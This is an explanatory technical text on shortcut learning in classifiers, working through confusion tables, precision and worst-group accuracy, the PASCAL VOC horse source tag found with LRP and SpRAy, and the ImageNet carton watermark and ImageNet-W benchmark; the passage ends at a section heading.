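To find out whether the watermark is responsible, a tester can compare the network's accuracy on the clean and watermarked test sets, for the affected class and for every other class. A *confusion table* sorts the test images by their true class and by the class the network predicted. The table here merges the nine other classes into one.

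| Test images | Mark added | Network answers "carton" | Correct answer other than "carton" | Wrong answer other than "carton" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cartons | No | 20 | – | 80 |
| 100 cartons | Yes | 95 | – | 5 |
| 900 others | No | 5 | 810 | 85 |
| 900 others | Yes | 360 | 495 | 45 |

Without the mark, the network correctly classifies 20 of the 100 carton photographs from the object and its surroundings. With the mark, it correctly classifies 95 of them, so the mark accounts for the extra 75. In the other five, evidence for another class outweighs the mark.

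Without the mark, the network classifies 810 of the 900 non-carton images correctly, labels five "carton", and confuses the other 85 among the nine remaining classes. With the mark added, it labels 360 of the 900 images "carton". It still classifies 495 correctly because the evidence for their own class outweighs the mark's effect. Confusions among the nine classes fall from 85 to 45 because some images that were already misclassified are now labeled "carton".

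That drop helps to rule out the possibility that the mark lowers accuracy only by covering part of the object, because the errors would then scatter over many classes instead of collecting in one. Many alterations lower accuracy across classes in this way. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) tested CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, on altered ImageNet images and found that changes of scale lowered accuracy by about 25% or more in every class. A useful control is therefore a second mark of the same size and contrast that never appeared in training.

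*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) ran a similar test on text. The classifier sorted reviews into positive and negative, and the planted cues were actors' names that appeared in only 0.3% of the training reviews. Each name raised accuracy on the class it was linked to and lowered it on the other. With the original names, the classifier got 84% of the positive and 70% of the negative test reviews right. With a name linked to positive reviews, these figures were 97% and 33%, and with a name linked to negative reviews, they were 54% and 87%.

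The test can also clear a suspected cue. In the photographs used in *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?* (2026), every image of malta peel, from a kind of orange, was a small, low-resolution file. A network could have learned to detect poor files instead of peel. When images of the other classes were degraded to check this, ConvNeXt-T reclassified none of them as malta peel and EfficientNet-B0 reclassified four. The degradation still lowered the networks' scores by 1.3 to 2.7 points on a measure that combines recall and precision, so someone who looked only at the drop might have concluded that the networks were using file quality as a cue.

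### What recall misses

Per-class accuracy, or recall, uses the row of the confusion table for one true class, while *precision* uses the column for one predicted class. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) defines precision as the fraction of images assigned to a class that belong to it. The same invented counts give very different impressions depending on the measure and on which test images carry the watermark.

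| Images with the mark | Carton recall | Carton precision | Share of all images called "carton" | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 80% | 2.5% | 83% |
| All | 95% | 21% | 45.5% | 59% |
| Cartons only | 95% | 95% | 10% | 90.5% |

Adding the mark to every image raises carton recall from 20% to 95%, but only 95 of the 455 images then classified as cartons are cartons. The damage is therefore visible in precision and not in recall. Similarly, the name raises recall on positive reviews from 84% to 97%, but it lowers their precision from 74% to 59% if the test set has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews.

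Recall in the other classes also falls, from 90% to 55% on average, but a tester who checks only cartons won't see the drop. Nobody testing on clean images will see it either, because no image in those classes carries the mark.

The share of all images that the classifier assigns to the class gives a similar warning to precision. In a balanced test of ten classes, this share should be near 10%, but it is only 2.5% on clean images and 45.5% when every image has the mark. A tester can measure it on any large set of unlabelled photographs, with and without the mark.

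In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) looked for this kind of damage from natural cues in ImageNet. About 15% of the hummingbird training images clearly show a bird feeder, and several classifiers label a feeder without any bird as a hummingbird. They point out that monitoring test performance cannot detect this error, since the test set need not contain feeders without birds. If another class shares the cue, the error can show up as lower recall for that class. For example, water jets are more common in training images of fireboats than of fountains, and networks label many fountains with jets as fireboats.

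For each of 100 cues, Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 photographs that show the cue but not the object. They then measured how well a classifier's probability for the class separates these photographs from real examples, where 1 is perfect. A large ConvNeXt was more accurate on ImageNet than a vision transformer (84.8% versus 81.1%) but scored lower on this measure (0.80 versus 0.85), so its higher accuracy did not come with less dependence on the cues. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ConvNeXt, because a smaller ConvNeXt was one of four networks that helped to select the photographs.

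### When the test images carry the mark too

The case where only cartons carry the mark scores best on every measure in the table. It is also the most likely case in practice if the training and test images come from the same collection. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, note that validation and test sets often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, so accuracy stays high throughout development. In PASCAL VOC, for example, the source tag on horse photographs also appears in the test images.

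Partial coverage hides the problem partially. If a share $q$ of the test cartons carries the mark, recall on cartons in percent is

$$95q + 20(1-q) = 20 + 75q .$$

The same network has a recall of 57.5% when half of the cartons have the mark, which still looks suspicious. When 93% of them have it ($q = 0.93$), recall reaches 90%, the same as in the other classes, and per-class accuracy no longer reveals the watermark.

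### Why a low score is weak evidence

A class can also score badly for reasons unrelated to a watermark. Cats are a hard class in CIFAR-10. *Cumulative-Goodness Free-Riding in Forward-Forward Networks* (2026) compared seven versions of a network with about 91% overall accuracy, and all of them scored only 74.5% to 80.2% on cats, mostly because they confused cats with dogs. Scores below 50% are not rare when there are many classes. *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging* (2026) merged several networks into one and tested it on a collection of textures. The median class had a recall of 82.5%, but 10.6% of classes were below 50%.

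Having too few training images of a class can affect its results in much the same way as a missing watermark. *Introduction to Computer Vision* describes a network trained on 90 images of trucks and 400 of every other class. It missed most trucks, usually classifying them as automobiles, but its "truck" predictions were mostly right. The invented network also has low recall and high precision on clean cartons.

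Some of a classifier's apparent errors may be due to wrong labels. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled ImageNet's validation images and found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect and that a third of the images showed objects from several classes. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used these annotations to show that wrong labels are concentrated among a classifier's apparent mistakes. Of the images that one ResNet-50 misses, 28% are mislabelled, as are 61% of those that 66 classifiers all miss. A score of 48% on 50 images means 26 misses. If 28% of these had wrong labels, excluding them would remove about seven images and raise the score on the remaining 43 to 56%. Label errors at the average rate would therefore explain some of a low score but not most of it, though a particular class may have a higher rate.

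*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) found similar complications while compiling a report on spurious cues for every ImageNet class. High scores for reliance on context sometimes came from object boxes that missed or only partly covered the object, or from classes that look alike. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) adds that searching for shortcuts is less informative in weak classifiers, where mistakes often come from insufficient learning or confusion between classes, and that high accuracy may hide shortcuts in strong classifiers.

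A tester can check whether the classifier relies on the mark by adding it to test images of cartons that lack it, or removing it from those that have it. A tester who removes the mark should also make the same kind of edit elsewhere in the image, to check that the edit itself doesn't lower accuracy.

Comparing different examples with and without the cue is less reliable, because one set may be easier to classify. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) trained a sound classifier on birdsong recorded with wind. The average of its recall on birds and its recall on all other sounds was 88.9% when the test birdsong had wind and 71.3% when it didn't. But the two tests used different bird recordings, and a second classifier, trained on birdsong without wind, also scored higher with the windy recordings (84.5% against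 76.2%). So about eight points of the first classifier's 18-point difference may come from easier recordings rather than from the wind cue.

### How much fifty images can tell

With 50 test images per class, each image is worth two percentage points. If the network's true accuracy on a class is $p$ and the test images are a random sample of $n$, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.48 \times 0.52}{50}} \approx 0.071$$

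for a class near 48%, or about seven points. A 95% interval runs from roughly 34% to 62%. Bolaños and colleagues, who also had about 50 test clips per class, report intervals of 4 to 8 points on either side.

A gap of 28 points is four standard errors, which is hard to attribute to luck if the class was chosen in advance, but it is weaker evidence if the class was picked because it scored lowest of 1,000. Even if every class had a true accuracy of 76%, chance alone would put the lowest score near 55%. A score of 48% is below that, but a tester who investigates the ten lowest-scoring classes should expect some of them to be there partly by chance.

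The four-way test is less noisy than a comparison of two separate sets of images because it uses the same images twice. Suppose the mark changes the answers for ten of 50 images, all from wrong to right, which raises recall by 20 points. If the mark were equally likely to help or hurt, all ten changes would go in the same direction in about one in 500 tests. With two separate sets of 50 images and scores near 50%, a gap of 20 points would arise by chance in about one in 20 tests.

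The share of all images assigned to the class can be estimated even more precisely. On 50,000 images, a share of 0.1% has a standard error of 0.014 percentage points. The damage that recall misses is therefore easier to measure than the damage it captures.

### Groups defined by class and cue

Each of the four rows of the confusion table is a group of images. The network's accuracy is 95% on marked cartons, 20% on unmarked cartons, 90% on unmarked images of other classes and 55% on marked images of other classes. *Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest of these figures, 20%. *Minority-group accuracy* covers both groups that break the usual pairing of cartons with the mark, so it includes the 55% as well as the 20%.

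On Waterbirds, a dataset where the background predicts the type of bird, *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports that standard training reached 90.7% accuracy on average but 64.9% on the worst group. When every training bird had its usual background, average accuracy was 74.8% and worst-group accuracy was 46.4%. The worst-group result also varies between studies. Standard training scored 57.3% in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) and 69.1% in *Change is Hard*, a benchmark by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023). One likely reason is that the smallest group has only 56 of the 4,795 training images. An improvement of a few points over another paper's figure is therefore weak evidence that a method is better.

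Worst-group accuracy can also mislead when there are several cues. Li and colleagues built UrbanCars, a set of composite images in which the background and a second object both predict the type of car. A standard network scored 97.6% on images with the same mix of backgrounds and objects as the training set. Its accuracy fell by 15.3 points when only the background was unusual for the type of car, 11.2 when only the second object was, and 69.2 when both were. Worst-group accuracy measures only the last case, not how much each cue contributes.

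Like other recall measures, worst-group accuracy ignores precision. Among the models that Yang and colleagues trained, those with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. Raising the constant $b_c$ for "carton" is a simple way to produce this trade-off. The network then recognises more unmarked cartons, but it also labels more other objects as cartons.

To calculate these figures, someone must record which images contain the cue. Yang and colleagues found that per-class accuracy can partly replace such records for deciding when to stop training. Across six datasets, stopping when accuracy on the worst class peaked left worst-group accuracy an average of 1.8 points below the best achievable, compared with 15.0 points when stopping at peak overall accuracy. The substitution works only if the validation images include enough exceptions to the cue. In the invented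 example with marks on all the cartons and nowhere else, accuracy on the worst class is 90%, which gives the developer no reason to stop earlier or later.

Other methods try to find the individual images a classifier gets wrong. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* identifies likely minority examples in the training set without using group labels, then gives them more weight in a second round of training. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were known.

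*Slice discovery* searches a classifier's errors for groups with something in common. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) applies it to medical images, looking for an attribute such that, within one class, images with it have a much higher error rate than images without it. For the clean cartons, the attribute would be the absence of the mark, which is awkward to search for. *CB-SLICE* (2026) identifies two difficulties: finding errors that share one clear cause, and describing that cause in terms people understand. It uses a network that first predicts named concepts and then derives the class from them, so it can trace errors to particular concepts. A watermark would presumably have to be one of those concepts to appear in the explanation.

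A search of this kind also needs enough examples of the failing group. Delzer and Bender kept the exceptions rare in their validation data, as they often are in medicine, and found that choosing between models became unreliable. In a simulation, *Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold* (2026) compared a subgroup that truly differed from the rest of the data with a larger one that did not. A common scoring rule ranked the larger one higher more than 20% of the time when the true subgroup had 30 or fewer samples.

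## The source tag on horse photographs in PASCAL VOC

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. About a fifth of its horse pictures have a source tag, a small line of text near the bottom edge crediting the photograph's source. In 2016, Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues reported in *Analyzing Classifiers* that one classifier used this tag to recognise horses. Apparently nobody had noticed this before, although the benchmark was almost ten years old. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues made the case famous in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), which linked it to the older story of a horse called Clever Hans.

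Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s who appeared to solve arithmetic problems by tapping out the answers with his hoof. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer. The horse had been responding to small changes in the questioner's posture. In machine learning, "Clever Hans" behaviour now means getting the right answer from an unintended cue, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* treats the term as equivalent to using a shortcut. Testing a classifier on clean and watermarked images follows the same logic as Pfungst's experiment, since it removes the cue without changing the task.

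The classifier that relied on the tag was a Fisher vector model, an older design with no neural network in it. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared it with a deep network, whose output hardly changed when they removed the tag. Retellings often get the classifier wrong. A set of study notes, y3-notes' *clever hans effect*, attributes the behaviour to a neural network and puts the tag on every horse photo. Delzer and Bender mention the tag in a discussion of neural networks, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* says the classifier identified horses "almost perfectly" because of it. A press release about the 2019 paper, Bernstein Network's *How intelligent is Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), was already vague, mentioning only "an AI system".

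### Fisher vectors and average pooling

A Fisher vector describes an image by statistics of its small patches. This model used a grey-scale copy of the photograph, at most 480 pixels long. At closely spaced points, a formula called SIFT summarises the edge directions in a patch as 128 numbers, which a second step compresses to 80. Unlike the filters of a convolutional network, SIFT does not change with training.

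The developer then fits 256 bell-shaped clusters to the patches of all the training images. Each cluster represents one kind of patch, for instance a vertical edge or a bit of grass. For each kind, the model records how common it is in the image, how far its patches differ on average from the typical one, and how much they vary. A patch with descriptor $l$ contributes

$$\Psi_{\mu_k}(l) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi_k}}\;\gamma_k(l)\;\frac{l-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

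to the part that measures the difference from the typical patch. Here $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and spread of kind $k$, $\pi_k$ is its share of all patches, and $\gamma_k(l)$, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which this patch belongs to it. The average over all patches, for all three statistics and all 256 kinds, is a list of about 41,000 numbers. A linear classifier for each of the 20 classes takes a weighted sum of them and answers yes or no, since one photograph can show both a horse and a person.

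So far the model works like GAP with a linear head, but two further steps make it less similar. Before the weighted sum, the model takes the square root of each average (keeping its sign) and scales the whole list to a standard length. Because this step is nonlinear, the image's score is no longer the mean of local scores. The model also uses a *spatial pyramid*, repeating the averaging for eight areas (the whole image, three strips and four quarters). It joins the results into one list of about 330,000 numbers, so the classifier has separate weights for the bottom left quarter, where many of the tags are. This puts the model somewhere between a GAP head and a flattened one.

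Both steps raise the pooled value of a small mark. In the worked example with 64 cells, a mark that responded no more strongly than the object had a pooled value of 0.125, compared with 1 for the object. Averaging over only the quarter of the grid that contains the mark raises its value to $4 \times 2/16 = 0.5$, and the square root raises this to 0.71. An object that covers half of that quarter stays at 1.

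The deep network, CaffeNet, did not use GAP either. It is a close relative of AlexNet and ends in fully connected layers. The horse tag is therefore good evidence that a classifier can pick up a watermark from averaged patch statistics, but it is not a test of GAP.

### Why the scores gave no warning

The benchmark's measure, as Everingham and Winn (2007), in *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes Challenge 2007 (VOC2007) Development Kit*, explain, is average precision. To calculate it for horses, a tester sorts all test images by their horse score and goes down the list. At each true horse, the tester notes what share of the images so far are horses. Average precision is essentially the mean of these shares, and it is 100% if every horse picture ranks above every other picture. Lapuschkin and colleagues report these results for the six animal classes, in percent:

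| Class | Fisher vector model | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45 | 81.60 |
| Cat | 59.92 | 81.10 |
| Sheep | 49.58 | 74.04 |
| Cow | 47.60 | 61.10 |
| Bird | 45.90 | 80.77 |
| Dog | 42.28 | 76.17 |
| Mean of all 20 classes | 59.99 | 72.12 |

The two models differ by 1.15 points on horses, which is not statistically significant. Anyone comparing them class by class would have looked into birds, dogs and sheep first.

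The Fisher model scores 20 points higher on horses than on any other animal, while the network does about as well on cats and birds as on horses. In hindsight, this is a hint that the Fisher model used the tag, but the tag can't be the main reason for its high score on horses. A classifier that ranked the tagged pictures first and everything else at random would have an average precision of only about 30%. The Fisher model must also have ranked many untagged horses well, whether or not it used other cues.

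About a fifth of the horse photographs in the test set have the tag, as in training. This is to be expected, because the organisers used half of the photographs for training and validation and half for testing, with nearly the same mix of classes in each. The first half has 287 horse photographs, so roughly 57 of them should have the tag, and the test half should have about as many. With a split like this, using the tag raises a classifier's test score, for the reasons given in the section on per-class accuracy.

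A benchmark score thus measures performance on more photographs from the same sources. How much the horse score overstates the model's ability is harder to determine. Lapuschkin and colleagues expect the Fisher model to miss horses in real-world use. The tag alone would not justify that expectation, because it appears on a fifth of the horse photographs, and missing all of those would lower recall by at most 20 points. The expectation is more plausible given the other cues they found, such as the hurdles at riding tournaments. The model could also mistake tagged pictures of other things for horses, and the one-fifth figure does not limit the number of those errors.

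### Tracing a score back to the pixels

Lapuschkin and colleagues found the tag with *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), a way to compute an attribution map. LRP starts with the score $f(x)$ that the model gives a class and passes it backwards, layer by layer, as shares called *relevance*. Under its *conservation rule*, no relevance may appear or disappear on the way, so the relevances $R_p$ of all pixels add up to the score:

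$$\sum_p R_p = f(x).$$

At each step, LRP divides a unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If input $i$ has the value $a_i$ and reaches unit $j$ through the weight $w_{ij}$, it contributes $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$ and receives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j .$$

If a unit has a relevance of 8 and its three inputs contribute 2, 3 and −1, for a total of 4, the inputs receive $8 \times 2/4 = 4$, $8 \times 3/4 = 6$ and $8 \times (-1)/4 = -2$, which add up to 8. An input that feeds several units receives the sum of its shares from them. In a GAP network, applying this rule to the head and then to the pooling layer gives each cell a relevance of $w_{ck} f_k(i,j)/HW$ for channel $k$. Apart from the constant $b_c$, this equals the cell's contribution to the logit in the class-score map.

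Other rules also conserve the total. For the deep network, Lapuschkin and colleagues used one that treats positive and negative contributions separately. It divides twice the unit's relevance among the positive contributions and the negative of the unit's relevance among the negative ones, so the three inputs in the example would receive 6.4, 9.6 and −8. For the Fisher model, they used a version of the basic rule, then spread each patch's relevance evenly over its pixels, which makes the map coarse. Some of the difference between the two models' maps therefore comes from the rules. Later work raised wider doubts about what can be concluded from such heatmaps.

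### Removing the tag and adding it to a car

On a tagged horse photograph, the Fisher model's relevance map was strongest over the tag in the bottom left corner, while the deep network's was strongest over the horse and rider. When Lapuschkin and colleagues edited out the tag, the Fisher model no longer recognised the horse, and the relevance in the corner disappeared. The deep network's decision and map barely changed.

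They also tested the effect of adding the tag, using a picture of a sports car that they had placed on a green meadow. The Fisher model correctly detected no horse in the picture without the tag, but detected one after they pasted the tag on.

These edits are better evidence than the maps because they change only the cue, but they cover only individual pictures. To assess the horse class as a whole, Lapuschkin and colleagues compared recall on test pictures with and without the tag. The Fisher model's recall was considerably higher on the tagged pictures, while the deep network's was about the same on both. Such comparisons can mislead. Both models did better on pictures with hurdles, yet the deep network's maps assign little relevance to the hurdles. The network probably did better because of the horses' pose, since these pictures show them from the front in mid-jump.

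The Fisher model relied partly on the animals themselves. Lapuschkin and colleagues divided the average relevance of pixels outside the box drawn around the object by the average inside it. For horses, this ratio was 0.40 in the Fisher model and 0.28 in the deep network, so pixels inside the box counted for more on average in both. The Fisher model's ratio for boats was 1.08 because it relied on the water below them, and it classified a photograph of a shipwreck on land as "aeroplane".

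### Whether deep networks are immune to the tag

Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the difference between the models partly to the spatial pyramid, which lets the Fisher model concentrate on one area of the picture, and partly to the small, uniform training set. The deep network was first trained on the much larger ImageNet, whose classes include zebras and sorrel horses, so it already had filters suited to horses.

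Other differences also make the comparison less informative. The network received each photograph at 256 pixels on its longer side, about half the size that the Fisher model could use, so the lettering was harder to make out. The Fisher model learned from VOC 2007, but Lapuschkin and colleagues fine-tuned the network on VOC 2012. *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Dataset and Challenge*, a set of slides by the organisers, Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues, describes a newly annotated dataset each year. The network may therefore have seen few tagged horses during fine-tuning, or none. If so, the tag's lack of effect on this network is little evidence about deep networks in general.

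The usual retelling is wrong about which model used the tag in 2016, but a deep network can learn to rely on it too. In *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2020) trained a convolutional network to separate a single class from everything else. When they used the VOC horse photographs, the network's heatmaps highlighted the tag. Their design is also closer to GAP than either of the earlier models, because the image's score is the mean of the scores at each position on a grid.

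### Sorting the maps into strategies

Checking thousands of heatmaps by eye for a highlighted tag is slow. *Spectral Relevance Analysis* (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, sorts the heatmaps into groups first. It computes an LRP heatmap for every picture of a class and shrinks the heatmaps to a common size, here 20 by 20. It then links each heatmap to the ones most similar to it and looks for groups with many links within them and few between them.

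To find the groups, SpRAy writes the links as a matrix $W$, where $w_{ij}$ is 1 if maps $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 otherwise. With $D$ as the diagonal matrix that holds each map's number of links, it calculates the eigenvalues of

$$L = D - W .$$

The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of completely separate groups. For example, if there are four maps, with the first linked to the second and the third to the fourth, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. If a weak link of 0.1 connects the second map to the third, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.095, 2 and about 2.1. Only one is now exactly zero, but the large jump after the second, called an *eigengap*, still shows the two groups. For the VOC pictures, SpRAy used a rescaled version of $L$ that makes classes of different sizes comparable.

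The Fisher model's horse maps had clear gaps after the third and fourth eigenvalues. Lapuschkin and colleagues identified four strategies:

- detecting a horse and rider
- detecting the tag in upright pictures
- detecting hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding
- detecting the tag in wide pictures

The deep network's horse maps formed a single group. Clustering the photographs instead of the maps grouped them by scene and colour, and did not separate those with the tag from the rest.

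A person still has to work out what the pictures in a group have in common. ViRelAy's *How to Analyze Classifiers and Datasets*, a guide to software for this purpose, examines the same Fisher model. The class "bird" forms one even cloud of points, whereas "horse" has several small clusters off to the side. The photographs in one of these clusters all have a copyright notice at the bottom, which is easy to miss at first glance. The other small clusters have notices with different wording.

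### Plain borders on aeroplane pictures

SpRAy also uncovered a shortcut in the deep network that Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye. CaffeNet accepts only square images, so they had padded wide photographs above and below by repeating the edge pixels. This padding is part of the input picture, unlike the zeros that a network adds inside its layers. Aeroplane pictures often have sky at the edges, so their padding was usually a plain blue band. In one small cluster of aeroplane heatmaps, the relevance was on these bands, and the network had evidently learned to treat them as a sign of an aeroplane.

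To check this, Lapuschkin and colleagues prepared the same photographs in five other ways. They filled the bands with random noise, random plain colours, a uniform sky blue or mirrored image content, or they cropped the picture to a square. All five lowered the average aeroplane score of the aeroplane pictures, random noise the most and sky blue the least. On pictures without aeroplanes, plain bands of a fitting colour raised the aeroplane score. The effect was stronger for bands at the top and bottom than at the sides, which fits the way people photograph things in the sky.

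The network did not depend on the bands alone. For aeroplanes, its ratio of relevance outside the box to relevance inside was 0.09, the lowest of any class. Its average precision on aeroplanes was 88.08%, its second-best result. The test pictures were padded in the same way as the training pictures. Lapuschkin and colleagues warn that this network might often report aeroplanes that are not there when a camera is pointed at the sky.

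## The Chinese watermark on carton photographs in ImageNet

SpRAy, which uncovered the plain borders on aeroplane pictures, also led researchers to a watermark on many of ImageNet's training photographs of the class "carton", a line of Chinese characters across the middle. According to Li and colleagues, the characters name carton factories or people to contact there. They conjecture that the link between cartons and such text already existed on the web, where the pictures come from. A factory that sells boxes has a reason to print its name on its photographs. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) adds that the carton photographs also often have a web address or a time stamp in the bottom right corner.

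Anders and colleagues reported the watermark first, in an article published in *Information Fusion* in 2022. They applied SpRAy to VGG-16 and found that the network used the characters to predict "carton". The article also introduced a repair called Class Artifact Compensation. Li and colleagues posted their paper later, in December 2022. They presented the watermark as a new discovery and showed how many other models respond to it. *SLANT* (2024), which describes a toolkit for finding spurious logos, credits Li and colleagues with finding the watermark by hand, but *Mark My Words* (Bykov, Müller and Höhne, 2023) also cites the article by Anders and colleagues.

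The horse tag in PASCAL VOC went unnoticed partly because the test pictures had it too. In ImageNet, none of the 50 carton photographs in the validation set has the Chinese watermark, and ResNet-50 classifies only 24 of them correctly. If a tenth of the training cartons had the watermark, a random sample of 50 would have none only about once in 200 draws, so either the watermark is rarer than that or the validation pictures came from somewhat different sources. In both cases, the low score on cartons was visible only because the training and validation sets differ.

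Heatmaps revealed the cue less clearly. ResNet-50's heatmaps for "carton" highlight the text, but the text lies on top of the box, so the model could be responding to either. Li and colleagues suggest that this is one reason earlier studies missed the cue. Adding the text to unmarked photographs removes the ambiguity. ResNet-50 had misclassified some validation photographs of cartons as a cradle, a paper towel, a printer and a modem, but it classified all of them as cartons once the text was added.

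### ImageNet-W

*ImageNet-W* is the watermarked version of the whole ImageNet validation set. Li and colleagues add the same text to all 50,000 images: the Chinese word for "shortcut", 捷径, three times in a row, in half-transparent white across the middle. They measure the effect with two differences in accuracy $A$:

$$\text{ImageNet-W Gap} = A_{\text{all}}^{\text{marked}} - A_{\text{all}}^{\text{clean}}, \qquad \text{Carton Gap} = A_{\text{carton}}^{\text{marked}} - A_{\text{carton}}^{\text{clean}} .$$

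A model that ignored the text would have an ImageNet-W Gap and a Carton Gap of zero, while one that uses it as a sign of a carton should have a negative ImageNet-W Gap and a positive Carton Gap. Li and colleagues advise against ranking models by accuracy on ImageNet-W itself, because a model that did better with the text than without it would also be relying on the text.

The table gives a few of their results. Accuracies are in percent, and the other figures are in percentage points. The last column is the average rise in the probability of "carton" over all 50,000 images.

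| Model | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-W Gap | Carton Gap | Rise in "carton" probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | −26.7 | +40 | +7.56 |
| ResNet-50, trained with CutMix | 78.5 | −14.8 | +22 | +1.92 |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.9 | −8.7 | +34 | +1.20 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, zero-shot | 76.5 | −4.4 | +12 | +0.01 |
| Average of all models compared | 78.6 | −10.7 | +26.7 | +1.74 |

CutMix is a training method that pastes part of one photograph into another and mixes their labels accordingly. A ViT, or vision transformer, is a network that cuts the image into patches and relates them through attention instead of sliding filters over it. "Zero-shot" means that CLIP was not trained on ImageNet's labels. It chooses the class whose name, written as a caption, best fits the image.

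With the text added, ResNet-50 recognises 44 of the 50 cartons instead of 24. Its average probability for "carton" across all images rises from 0.07% to about 7.6%. With 1,000 equally common classes, the average should be about 0.1%.

The watermark lowers accuracy more than the carton predictions seem to explain. ResNet-50 loses 26.7 points of accuracy, or about 13,350 images, while the probability that moves to "carton", summed over images, is equivalent to only about 3,780 images. The comparison is rough, because a class can have the highest score with much less than half of the probability. In CLIP, however, "carton" gains almost no probability while accuracy falls by 4.4 points. The ImageNet-W Gap thus also includes errors unrelated to cartons, for example because the text covers part of the object or resembles something else. The Carton Gap measures the shortcut more directly, but it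 uses only 50 images, so small differences between models mean little.

Average pooling dilutes the text's effect because the text covers only a small part of the image. Six characters at a font size of 36 pixels make a strip of about 216 by 36 pixels, which is 15% of a standard input image and roughly one of the seven rows in ResNet-50's final grid. Suppose a photograph's logit for "goldfish" is 5 higher than its logit for "carton". If the text affected only that one row, it would have to shift the difference by more than 7 × 5 = 35 on average across the row's cells to change the prediction. In practice, neighbouring cells can also contribute because the text is in their receptive fields, and the characters may hide part of the fish. Li and colleagues' paper includes an example in which the text changes the prediction from goldfish to carton.

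They repeated the test on ImageNetV2, a newer set of test photographs for the same classes. ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 26.1 points, almost as much as before. It recognised seven more cartons with the text than without, but this set has only ten carton photographs.

### Whether the wording matters

The watermarks in the training set are names, and none of them needs to contain the word "shortcut". Li and colleagues conclude that the presence of a watermark matters and its content does not. They tested this on ResNet-50 with other texts:

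| Added text | Script | ImageNet-W Gap | Carton Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Shortcut", three times | Chinese | −26.64 | +40 |
| The numbers one to six | Chinese | −6.12 | +22 |
| "Shortcut", twice | Korean | −12.30 | +34 |
| "Shortcut" | Japanese | −2.66 | +18 |
| "Shortcut" | Latin | −6.39 | +8 |
| The letters a to l | Latin | −5.54 | +4 |
| "Shortcut" | Arabic | −7.79 | +4 |

The results only partly support the conclusion. The meaning of the text is clearly irrelevant, but its appearance matters a lot. Korean text converts 17 additional cartons, while the Latin alphabet converts only two, which is little more than noise. The Chinese numbers one to six have very few strokes and reduce overall accuracy barely more than the Latin letters do, yet they convert 11 cartons. Li and colleagues suggest that the effect grows with the text's resemblance to the dense characters on the training photographs.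 This is consistent with a network that adds up responses to local shapes, because a character with many strokes contains more such shapes.

The Latin letters also serve as a rough control. Text with no link to cartons lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by five or six points, so about 20 points of its 26.7-point drop come from something specific to the dense Chinese characters.

Li and colleagues chose the text in the first row partly because it had the largest effect on ResNet-50. This choice makes the benchmark sensitive but somewhat unfair to ResNet-50 in comparisons. A text chosen for its effect on a vision transformer might have narrowed the difference between the two models.

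### The watermark in CLIP's training data

Zero-shot CLIP hasn't learned from ImageNet's training photographs, so its Carton Gap can't come from them. Li and colleagues looked for another source in LAION, a public collection of captioned web pictures used to train some versions of CLIP, and found carton photographs with the same kind of watermark. They describe this as the first real-world example of a shortcut in a training set with billions of images. Collecting more pictures from the web evidently doesn't remove a cue that is common there.

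It is less clear how strongly CLIP depends on the mark. A Carton Gap of 12 points is a net change of six photographs. The version trained on LAION-400M also gives "carton" 13.8 points more probability on carton photographs with the text, which supports the explanation, but the rise is only 1.75 points for the original version, trained on OpenAI's own collection. Neither version recognised more of the ten cartons in ImageNetV2 with the text than without it.

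The results for SWAG, a group of models pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures, suggest that ImageNet itself adds to the problem. Li and colleagues tested four SWAG networks in two forms. In one, only the last layer had learned from ImageNet, and in the other the whole network had. The Carton Gap was larger in the second form every time:

| SWAG network | Only the last layer trained on ImageNet | Whole network trained on ImageNet |
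|---|---|---|
| RegNet-32gf | +22 | +30 |
| ViT-B/16 | +18 | +24 |
| ViT-L/16 | +6 | +20 |
| ViT-H/14 | +8 | +18 |

Each difference amounts to only three to seven photographs, but all four are in the same direction. Training the whole network shrank the ImageNet-W Gap in all four cases, so it made the network more robust to the text in general but more reliant on it for cartons.

### Other classes that respond to the text

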